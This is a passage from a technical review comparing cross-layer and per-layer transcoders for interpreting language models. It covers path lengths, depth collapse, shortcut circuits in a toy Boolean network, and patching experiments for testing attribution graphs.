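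Whether a drifting feature is one feature or many depends on how features are identified. Yun and colleagues, whose earlier work Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues discuss, counted two features as the same if they had the same direction. By that standard, a feature that drifts far enough becomes a succession of different features, each helping to cause the next. Crosscoders instead match features that fire on the same text, so the whole succession is one feature. Neither standard is wrong, but whether the influence counts as direct depends on which one is used.

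A dictionary can also make a feature look more widely shared than it is. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four small models, and measured how many layers each feature depends on with

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} D_{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} D_{\ell}},$$

where $D_\ell$ is the feature's dependence on layer $\ell$. The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. When they used the length of the decoder vectors as $D_\ell$, the average was above 7. When they instead blanked out one layer's input at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed, the average was only about 2.

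So wide decoders don't show that a feature draws on many layers. Each CLT feature can draw on only one, because it has a single encoder. But the low score doesn't show that the concept is missing from the other six layers. Neighbouring residual streams contain much of the same information, so a crosscoder may not need to read it more than once.

### Path lengths in an 18-layer model

The difference between dictionaries is large in practice. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs on their 18-layer model, with 10 million features in total for each:

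| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The evaluation used 260 short passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with its books removed. For each passage, the model ranked the correct next token first but gave it a probability below 80%, which excludes the easiest predictions. One passage ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The replacement and completeness scores are averages over the unpruned graphs. The text describes path length as an average over the same kind of passages, also without pruning, but the table that lists the two path-length values links them to graphs of a single prompt about capital cities.

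With CLTs, the average path of 2.3 edges passes through 1.3 features between a token and the output. With PLTs, the average is 3.7 edges and 2.7 features, roughly double the number of intermediate features. Many of the important paths in CLT graphs must therefore go from a token to one feature and then straight to the output. Someone who looked only at these graphs could easily conclude that long jumps are the norm, while PLT graphs of the same model would suggest more chains.

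The gap in replacement scores looks like strong evidence that the CLT is the better description, but most of it may follow from the difference in path length. The completeness scores mean that features and tokens explain about four-fifths of an influential node's input in both kinds of graph. If every step back from the output loses about a fifth of the influence to errors, the fraction that reaches the tokens should be about

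$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{for CLTs}, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{for PLTs}.$$

These rough estimates are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. PLTs explain each step almost as well as CLTs do, but their graphs have more steps, and some influence is lost at each one. If the extra steps are real, PLTs score lower partly because their graphs include those steps. Errors also bias both average path lengths downward, probably more for PLTs than for CLTs.

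The two dictionaries also differ in size. In a 17-layer CLT, a first-layer feature has 17 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one. If the features are spread evenly across layers, the average is nine, compared with one for a PLT feature, so the CLT has about five times as many parameters, counting encoders. The extra parameters don't seem to account for all of the CLT's advantage. At equal training cost, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally got higher replacement scores in GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse". It lists as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

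### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the difference in path length to amplification. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length seven of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain.

Amplification would make sense in this model, because its residual stream grows from layer to layer. On this reading, the seven Copenhagen features all serve to keep the city's name readable, and a graph is clearer if it shows them as one feature. Such a graph is also more robust, because a PLT dictionary may lack one of the features in a chain, and tracing then stops at an error node. If each of seven features independently had a 10% chance of being missing, the chain would be complete only 48% of the time.

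But in the PLT graph, some of the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other through successive layers. A purely repetitive chain would not include this interaction, and the CLT graph does not show it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

A small invented example shows why this matters. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths of the Copenhagen and Denmark signals, starting at 1 and 0, and suppose that each layer adds half of each signal to the other:

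| After layer | Copenhagen | Denmark | Copenhagen if Denmark stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 1 |

A single Copenhagen feature that reads at the start could reproduce the second column exactly on this prompt by writing an extra 0.25 at the second layer and 0.5 at the third. But if we suppressed Denmark, the real Copenhagen signal would stay at 1, while the CLT would still predict 1.75. The two descriptions predict different effects of an intervention, so they are not just different ways of counting the same steps.

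But the PLT graph could be the misleading one, because PLTs are also trained stand-ins for the model's MLPs, and the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark might exist only in them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that "hopping back" from a late layer to the layer where a cross-layer feature first appears probably gives a causal account that differs from what happens in the model.

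### Whether features survive from one layer to the next

Merging nodes across layers is easiest to justify if adjacent layers contain the same features. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested this on the residual stream of Gemma 2. They paired each layer's features one to one with the next layer's, choosing the pairing that minimized the total squared difference between the features' weights. Before comparing the weights, they rescaled them by each feature's firing threshold, because the thresholds grow along with the residual stream.

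Another language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features along 100 paths, each 16 layers long. It found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the earliest layers, but the number began to rise after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that the early result reflects their tools more than the model. The number of active features varied widely among the autoencoders for the early layers, and early features may respond to too many different things for a short description to capture. One-to-one pairing is also a poor way to study change, because it gives every feature exactly one successor, even if the feature has split in two or disappeared.

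Virtual weights allow a feature to have several successors. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes how to use them to find a feature's "ancestors" in an earlier layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use them too, but also train each layer's features to predict which features will be active in the next. They calculate what share of the total absolute virtual weight from a feature to the next layer's features goes to the strongest connection.

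In GPT-2 Large, the strongest successor of a feature that fires on praise such as "excellent performance" received 31%, 29% and 27% of the total at the three steps from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features changed more. A speech feature split into one for what someone said (22%) and another for who said it (18%). Some attribution features merged. A feature for local syntax gradually lost any clear successor, as the largest share fell from 17% to 7%.

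How persistent features appear depends strongly on the dictionary. The table gives the average share that goes to a feature's five strongest successors in GPT-2 Large, as measured by Kaneko and colleagues:

| Dictionary | Share of the top five successors |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 23% |
| PLTs | 30% |
| CLT | 34% |
| Crosscoder | 37% |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 55% |

All five dictionaries describe the same model. The last has an advantage because its training rewards predictable successors. When Kaneko and colleagues trained a version for just as long without that objective, the share was only 31%. Some predictability also arises because the residual stream changes slowly between layers. Using one layer's stream as the prediction for the next gave an average $R^2$ of 0.32 across eight models for the inputs to the features, compared with 0.59 for the sparse-to-sparse method.

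To check whether meaning was preserved, one language model described each of 50 features from layer 17 and its strongest successor. A second language model, which wasn't told which method had produced them, judged that the two expressed the same concept in 72% of cases for the dictionary designed for continuity, 48% for a rival dictionary trained to preserve the model's outputs, and 2% for random pairs. So even with the first dictionary, more than a quarter of the strongest successors seemed to mean something else. GPT-2 may also be an unusually favourable case, because its layers don't tend to undo their neighbours' writes, a tendency Patrawala and colleagues found in most newer models.

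These results limit how far the choice of dictionary can settle whether influence is direct or chained. A CLT could reasonably represent the praise feature as one node from layer 14 to layer 17, and whether its influence counts as direct or chained would then be a matter of convention. But the speech feature's two successors carry different information, so a dictionary that gave all three a single node would lose the distinction between what someone said and who said it.

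## Whether cross-layer features erase real intermediate steps

If a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges steps that perform different computations, and not just repeated copies of one feature, the short paths in its graphs are poor evidence that features act directly across many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues hoped to limit this risk by training the CLT on varied text and making it reproduce every MLP's output, not only the model's final prediction. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a tiny network in which both precautions fail. They call a circuit faithful if the features it presents as causes match the intermediate computations found by disabling parts of the model.

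### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, so there is no doubt about how the network works. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

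$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron, which reads the other four:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The expression is true for the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$. On this input, $e = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. Layer 1 computes $i = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$. If we change $c$ to 1, so that $c$ and $d$ are equal, then $g$ and $h$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. Only $e$ still fires, so $i = \text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$.

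Lange and colleagues use direction to distinguish a real chain from a single feature that several layers build together. If a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote and writes in a largely perpendicular direction, it has computed something new. In this network, each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so by that standard the network has two separate steps.

They then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features in layer 0, and none of its layer 1 features ever fired. Four of the eight correspond to the four combinations of inputs that make the expression true, and these set the outputs of both layers. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels the outputs that depend on it. The CLT had become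 a lookup table, and a graph built from it would show the inputs acting on $i$ through one feature instead of two.

One can write down a simpler shortcut of this kind by hand:

$$i' = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3).$$

Each term is 1 for one of the four true combinations and 0 for the other 15 inputs. On the first input above, the second term is $\text{ReLU}(4-3) = 1$ and the others are 0. On the second input, every term is 0, since the largest is $\text{ReLU}(2-3) = 0$. So $i'$ equals $i$ on all 16 inputs, even though it doesn't use $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

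Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reproduced the network perfectly, and they kept both steps. Their layer 1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fire only when the expression is true. The PLTs and the CLT had about the same number of active features, two per input. The CLT could have represented the PLTs' faithful solution with all its cross-layer decoders set to zero, but training produced a shortcut instead.

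### Why the training objective favours shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues train a CLT to minimise its reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty,

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is a single long vector that joins all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large.

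The length of the joined vector follows Pythagoras' theorem. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of length $r$, then

$$\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = \sqrt{N}\,r.$$

The alternative is $N$ separate features that each write to one layer, with a total length of $Nr$. With $N = 4$, the separate features have a total length of $4r$, while one feature with four decoders has a length of $2r$. The first decoder contributes $r$ of that length, and the other three together add another $r$.

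The tanh can make the difference larger still. Let $u = c\,r\,a$ be the input to the tanh for a feature with one decoder. The penalties, in units of $\lambda$, are:

| $u$ | One feature with four decoders | Four features with one decoder each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.98 |

For strongly active features, the penalty is therefore close to a count of the active ones, and extra decoders add almost nothing to it. The calculation assumes that all the vectors have the same length and that the features activate equally strongly.

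Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of features active, a method known as TopK, so extra decoders aren't penalized. In the version described in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), extra decoders can even help a feature get selected. Features from all layers compete for the same places and are ranked by their activation times the length of their joined decoder vector. A feature that writes to more layers therefore ranks higher, other things being equal.

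Replacing a deep circuit with a shallow one usually takes many more units, but the sparsity penalty applies only to features that fire. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, while a shortcut with one feature for each true combination would need $2^{10}$ = 1,024 for the final output alone. Yet when the ten-pair expression is true, 11 neurons fire in the two-step network, whereas the shortcut needs only one feature. Dictionary size therefore limits shortcuts much more than the sparsity penalty does, and dictionaries can have millions of features. Still, a language model deals with far more combinations of inputs than any dictionary could list. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible there, which would make the CLT more likely to learn the real steps.

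### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Lange and colleagues use the term *depth collapse* for a CLT's tendency to move the work of later layers into features that read from early layers. If depth collapse happens in language models, more features should fire in the early layers of a CLT than in the early layers of comparable PLTs.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers had especially few, while the PLTs had similar numbers at every depth. They trained the PLTs together on the sum of their losses, so the PLTs could also have divided their active features unevenly among the layers.

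Other CLTs distribute their features differently. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that the number of features a CLT uses generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. Zhuo and colleagues found an intermediate pattern in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Their method allows each token 360 active features in total, and training determines how these are divided among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, layer 16 received the most (14.4), and the last layer received only 0.9.

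For most of the model, this division reflects how hard each layer is to reproduce. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer and measured how much of each MLP's output it failed to explain. From layer 5 to layer 27, this unexplained amount correlated at 0.85 with the number of features each layer received when the division was free. The early layers are an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output is easy to reproduce, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the extra decoders that Lange and colleagues described, since these don't add to the number of active features. They explain the shortage in the last layers the same way, since earlier features already reproduce part of those layers' output.

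The imbalance in GPT-2 therefore does not occur in every model, and in Qwen3-8B any collapse is far from complete. The late layers look depleted, but we can't tell from the counts whether this is harmful, because a CLT that only merged repeated copies of the same feature would also need few new features near the end.

The same problem affects a second comparison by Lange and colleagues, on Gemma 2 2B. They built attribution graphs with a public CLT and with PLTs from Google DeepMind, and measured how much of the contribution to the most likely next token came from features up to layer $n$:

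$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}.$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The study reports 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another. With PLTs, $C(n)$ rose roughly in a straight line, so every layer contributed about equally. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

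Some of this difference follows from how a CLT works. Suppose a concept first appears in layer 1 and each of the next ten layers writes it again at the same strength, without computing anything new. PLTs would divide the contribution evenly among the 11 layers, while a CLT could assign all of it to layer 1 without erasing any meaningful step. The two dictionaries also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed. Lange and colleagues call the evidence from real models indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits.

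A measurement by Shabalin and Piotrowski gives a better idea of which features do the long-range writing. For public CLTs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they calculated the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to layers after the one it reads:

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \lVert d_{\ell'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \lVert d_{\ell'} \rVert^2},$$

where $d_{\ell'}$ is the vector that a feature in layer $\ell$ writes to layer $\ell'$. The share was generally above 0.8 for features that don't resemble any single neuron. In late layers there was also a distinct group of features that read nearly the same direction as a real neuron, and their share was only about 0.5.

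A feature in the first of 26 layers that wrote equally to all of them would have a share of 25/26, or 0.96, so a high share is not suspicious in itself. The difference between the two groups is more informative. The features with the clearest counterpart in the model write more to their own layer, while the long-range writing comes mostly from features with no such counterpart. We would expect this if some cross-layer writes replaced computation that the model does later, but a feature that several layers compute together would look much the same.

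### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The choice of dictionary can change what a researcher concludes about a model. The MIT licence, a standard free software licence, permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B completes this phrase with "sell", and Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether it does so purely from memory.

The PLT graph contains two important groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of this kind, such as "edit", "build" and "move". Together they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. The present-tense features get their input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even in a memorised passage,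 and memory adds a correction.

The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that fires at every comma in the licence's list of verbs. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Judging by this graph, the model recognises the licence and looks up the next word.

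To check that the present-tense features weren't specific to the licence, they had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Steering the features with a strength of −0.7 made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, this steering shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

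These checks show that the features are general and that the directions they write affect the tense of the output. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions as an intermediate step. Lange and colleagues steered two features, in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, so what the features write goes almost straight to the output. Pushing the residual stream along a direction that favours present-tense verbs would change the tense whether or not an earlier part of the model usually pushes it that way.

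One reader objected that the CLT may have just missed a feature, as any dictionary of limited size will. Lange replied that CLTs systematically miss features in the middle of a computation because the training objective rewards skipping them. A single prompt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the two lead to different predictions. If the omissions are random, they should be about as common in early layers as in late ones, and larger dictionaries should recover the missing features. If the training objective causes the omissions, a larger dictionary could make the problem worse by leaving more room for lookup tables.

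### Whether PLTs invent steps

The licence example also depends on the PLTs representing the model's computation correctly. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may really use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be faithful and the grammatical step would be an artifact of the PLTs.

A transcoder for a single layer can certainly misrepresent that layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, using

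$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The transcoder normally found these two features for each input. But when one particular data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that detected $p$ as a whole and wrote the complete answer, although the original network treats $p$ like any other input. Such features appeared only when Olah combined repeated data with pressure towards sparsity.

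The sparsity penalty falls here in the same way as in a CLT. The vector $p$ has length $\sqrt{3}$, so one feature that writes it incurs a smaller penalty than three features that each write a vector of length 1. In Olah's example, however, the transcoder replaces three parallel features with one, and it doesn't add a step between layers. Olah also notes that PLTs can go wrong only to a limited extent, because each must predict the true state of the stream using a single nonlinear step. He compares this to a sorting program that has to match the contents of another program's memory after every operation, and so probably uses the same algorithm.

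A CLT must match the same states, but it can compute them in advance. In the Boolean network, it computed layer 1's output before layer 0 had written anything, like a sorting program that calculates every later state of the memory from the unsorted list. Matching each layer's output is therefore a much weaker safeguard against skipping intermediate steps for CLTs than for PLTs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a stronger reason to doubt PLTs. In a PLT with about 32,000 features, only 9,800 closely matched a feature from a second training run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of single neurons. They also compared Jacobians, which measure how the output changes with small changes in the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of several PLTs had cosine similarities of only 0.20 to 0.30 with the real MLP's Jacobian, and the agreement came mostly from the neuron-like features. Olah warns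 against expecting a perfect match, since superposition would blur the real MLP's Jacobian. But if most features in a PLT change from one training run to the next, an extra node in a PLT graph may well not be a real step.

Olah's result is also relevant to the MIT licence. The licence is so common that it probably appears many times in the transcoders' training data, and this kind of repetition leads transcoders to memorise. Either dictionary could therefore have learned to recognise the licence as a whole even if the model doesn't. The PLTs still produced general features for grammar despite this repetition, which makes their account somewhat more believable. But Lange also mentions that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest case for a lookup table, and he has no explanation for this.

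### Cutting the handoff between layers

One reader of the study argued that the CLT's missing steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested trying the Boolean network on numbers other than ±1. The hand-written shortcut $i'$ fails this test. For $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=1$, the network computes $e = \text{ReLU}(2+1-1) = 2$ and then $i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. In the shortcut, the largest terms are $\text{ReLU}(3-3) = 0$, so $i' = 0$.

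Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but he considered faithfulness a stricter requirement. For example, two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one using repeated addition and the other the method children learn at school. In his view, the purpose of a CLT is to help us understand how the original model solved the task.

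Comparing outputs may not distinguish CLTs from PLTs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two gave very similar classification results when they replaced the MLPs of an image model. Their predictions differ more clearly when someone changes the intermediate steps.

Lange and colleagues therefore propose testing whether layer B depends on an earlier layer A by removing A's contribution from what B reads, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. If A and B are building one feature side by side, the behaviour should persist, because B doesn't need A's contribution. The behaviour should fail if B turns A's result into something new.

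In the Boolean network, this means hiding $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from layer 1. On the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, layer 1 then computes $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, and the output changes from true to false. The CLT's layer 0 features read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so the CLT would still predict 1. The CLT is therefore wrong about the mechanism, even though it matches every output of the unmodified network.

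For whole layers, the change that the cut makes to B's output is the joint part, which Kim and Lim found to be large in trained language models. Whole layers therefore often fail the test, but how often individual CLT features would fail it is an open question. Removing only one feature's contribution is easy in the Boolean network, where every value has its own direction. This is harder in a real model because features overlap, other layers may hold copies of the same information, and the edited stream may be unlike any input B received in training.

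The test would also count the copies in an amplification chain as separate steps, because cutting the handoff between them would weaken or stop the later copies. But the copies all write in roughly the same direction, so the direction criterion treats them as a single feature. The two criteria could therefore disagree about a chain of Copenhagen features.

### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising near-term remedy to be changing the sparsity penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's separate decoder vectors, instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A feature with four decoders of length $r$ would then count as $4r$, the same as four features with one such decoder each.

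A researcher who had tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. It did widen the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may also explain why the change had so little effect. With $u = 1$, adding up the lengths raises the penalty on the four-decoder feature only from 0.96 to 1.00, while the total penalty on four separate features is still 3.05. The change makes these penalties about equal only when $u$ is small, so it may need a penalty function that doesn't level off.

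Another option is to discourage large differences between layers in the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues tested an extreme case, a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer, and their results suggest that the constraint makes the CLT only modestly worse. It left 27.6% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.1% when active features could be divided freely among layers, and its replacement score was 0.58 instead of 0.62. But forcing a layer to use features doesn't guarantee that they correspond to real steps, and Lange and colleagues warn that it could create spurious ones in layers that do little.

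Limiting how far a feature can write would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs a set of decoders for each of 3,240 pairs of layers. If each feature could write to only five layers, the CLT would need about 400 sets. But a feature could still skip steps within its window. In the Boolean network, even a two-layer window would permit the whole shortcut, so the limit would help only where the real steps are far apart.

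The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues lists restricting the range of layers as an open question, mainly as a way to save computation. The closest published example is in *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a CLT that covers just two neighbouring layers of a chess-playing model. The researchers chose this design because computing power was limited and those layers seemed the most interpretable. They report how well the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs but don't test whether it skips steps.

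Lindsey and colleagues also tested incremental CLTs, in which each feature has an encoder in every layer and its activation is the running total of the encoders' contributions. A feature that starts in layer 3 can therefore become more active because of input from layer 6, and a graph could show that later input. In GPT-2, incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and adding a linear connection from each layer's input to its output made them match ordinary CLTs. However, the aim was to save memory, and the comparison measured reconstruction and replacement scores, which can be high even if a CLT skips intermediate steps.

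More direct remedies would reward a transcoder for matching the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Lange and colleagues suggest favouring features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer. Olah proposes penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which one can estimate cheaply with random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \big\rVert^2.$$

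In his absolute-value example, this removed the feature that had memorised $p$, although it slightly distorted some of the others.

Jacobian matching would also expose the shortcut in the Boolean network. On the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, a small increase in $e$ raises the real output $i$ by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. The CLT has no active features in layer 1, so its derivative is 0. But a CLT feature that harmlessly merges two parallel layers would also fail this test, because the second MLP's output depends on its input, while the CLT has already fixed that part of the output a layer earlier. A Jacobian-matching penalty applied at each layer would discourage nearly all cross-layer writing and push the CLT back towards a set of PLTs.

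## Whether chains in the graph predict what interventions do

Lange and colleagues could tell that their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had skipped a step because they had built the network by hand. Nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model, so researchers test an attribution graph by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

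Researchers have to test a chain by intervening in the original model because the graph describes the local replacement model. Error terms make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt, even if it computes them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. A multi-hop path is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, warn that the graph's indirect effects "may not even exist" in the original model.

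### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A researcher can easily switch off a per-layer transcoder (PLT) feature by subtracting what it writes at its own layer and letting the rest of the model run. A CLT feature writes to many layers. The obvious way to switch it off, subtracting each of its decoder vectors as the model reaches the corresponding layer, can count the feature's effect twice.

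Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP writes its unit only because it has read the unit from layer 2. If we subtract the layer 2 unit, the layer 3 MLP stops writing its own. Subtracting the feature's layer 3 decoder vector as well then leaves −1 instead of 0. The intervention has removed 3 units, although the feature supplied only 2. Over many layers, the excess can grow large.

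Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. Then they choose a range of layers, add the change in what the feature writes to the recorded outputs in that range, and hold them at the adjusted values. Only the layers after the range can respond to the change. In the example, a range covering layers 2 and 3 removes exactly 2 units, because the layer 3 MLP can't react to the missing input from layer 2.

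The same restriction hides real reactions. If the source is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the activation of a feature in layer 3 may change, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of that change's downstream effects.

*Iterative patching* lets those reactions happen. It recalculates the transcoder features layer by layer within the range, then puts the resulting state back into the original model. However, the transcoder's errors accumulate as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. The recalculation also assumes the interactions between features that the experiment is supposed to check. Ameisen and colleagues therefore mostly use constrained patching.

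### Effects that are almost bound to appear

With attention patterns frozen, constrained patching confirms direct edges almost automatically. If the patched range extends to the layer where the target feature reads its input, the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, using the same decoder vectors, routes and encoder vector.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes some word. If we suppress A, Ameisen and colleagues say the drop in B comes "for free". Whether C and the word also respond is informative, because that depends on how the model's own MLPs react to the change in B.

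How strictly an intervention tests a long direct edge from a CLT feature depends on where the patching range ends. For example, a feature might read at layer 2, write to layers 2 to 10 and have a direct edge to a target in layer 11. If the range covers all nine layers, the edge passes automatically. If the range stops at layer 4, the patch changes only the first three writes, and the rest of the expected effect will appear only if the MLPs in layers 5 to 10 change their outputs in response. If they do, those MLPs mediate part of the effect that the graph shows as a single direct edge. Ending the range early in this way resembles the handoff test that Lange and colleagues proposed.

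Checking each link of a chain separately does not show that the first feature affects the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a hiker who survives by ducking when a boulder rolls towards them. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, A might add 1 to B, and B might add 1 to C, while A also subtracts 1 from C directly. Suppressing A changes B, and suppressing B changes C, but suppressing A leaves C unchanged because A's two effects on C cancel.

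Mueller argues that such failures should be common in neural networks unless all of A's influence on C has to pass through B. Validating a two-step chain requires measuring A's effect on C. Even then, finding no effect doesn't prove that the chain is absent, since another path may have cancelled its effect.

### Moving the end of the patched range

Constrained patching can reveal mediation, as in the acronym prompt, where "Analytics" promotes "DAG" mostly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each "Analytics" feature over ranges that started at layer 1 and ended at different layers.

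If the graph is right, the effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13 and then weaken as the range extends towards the end of the model. The experiment showed this pattern. The intermediate features can still respond when the range ends before layer 13. Once the range covers their layers, the intervention holds the MLP outputs there fixed, apart from what the "Analytics" feature itself writes, so those outputs keep promoting "DAG" as they did before.

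This decline is better evidence for a chain than the fact that suppressing "Analytics" lowers the probability of "DAG". If the signal reached the output only through attention heads, fixing the MLP outputs in later layers should not weaken the effect. The decline therefore shows that late MLPs mediate the effect. But fixing their outputs stops every feature in those layers from passing on a change, so the decline doesn't show that the "say _A" and "say DA_" features do most of the mediating.

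The sweep also used strong steering, setting the features to a large negative multiple of their normal activation. Ameisen and colleagues often need steering this strong to change the output. When they reversed the sign of the "say _A" group, which contains only one feature, the answer changed only slightly, and the effect wasn't clear until −5 times the normal activation. They suspect that their features capture each mechanism incompletely, so that weaker interventions leave much of it intact. Strong steering can show that a pathway exists, but it is a poor measure of how much influence the pathway normally has.

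### Dallas, Texas and Austin

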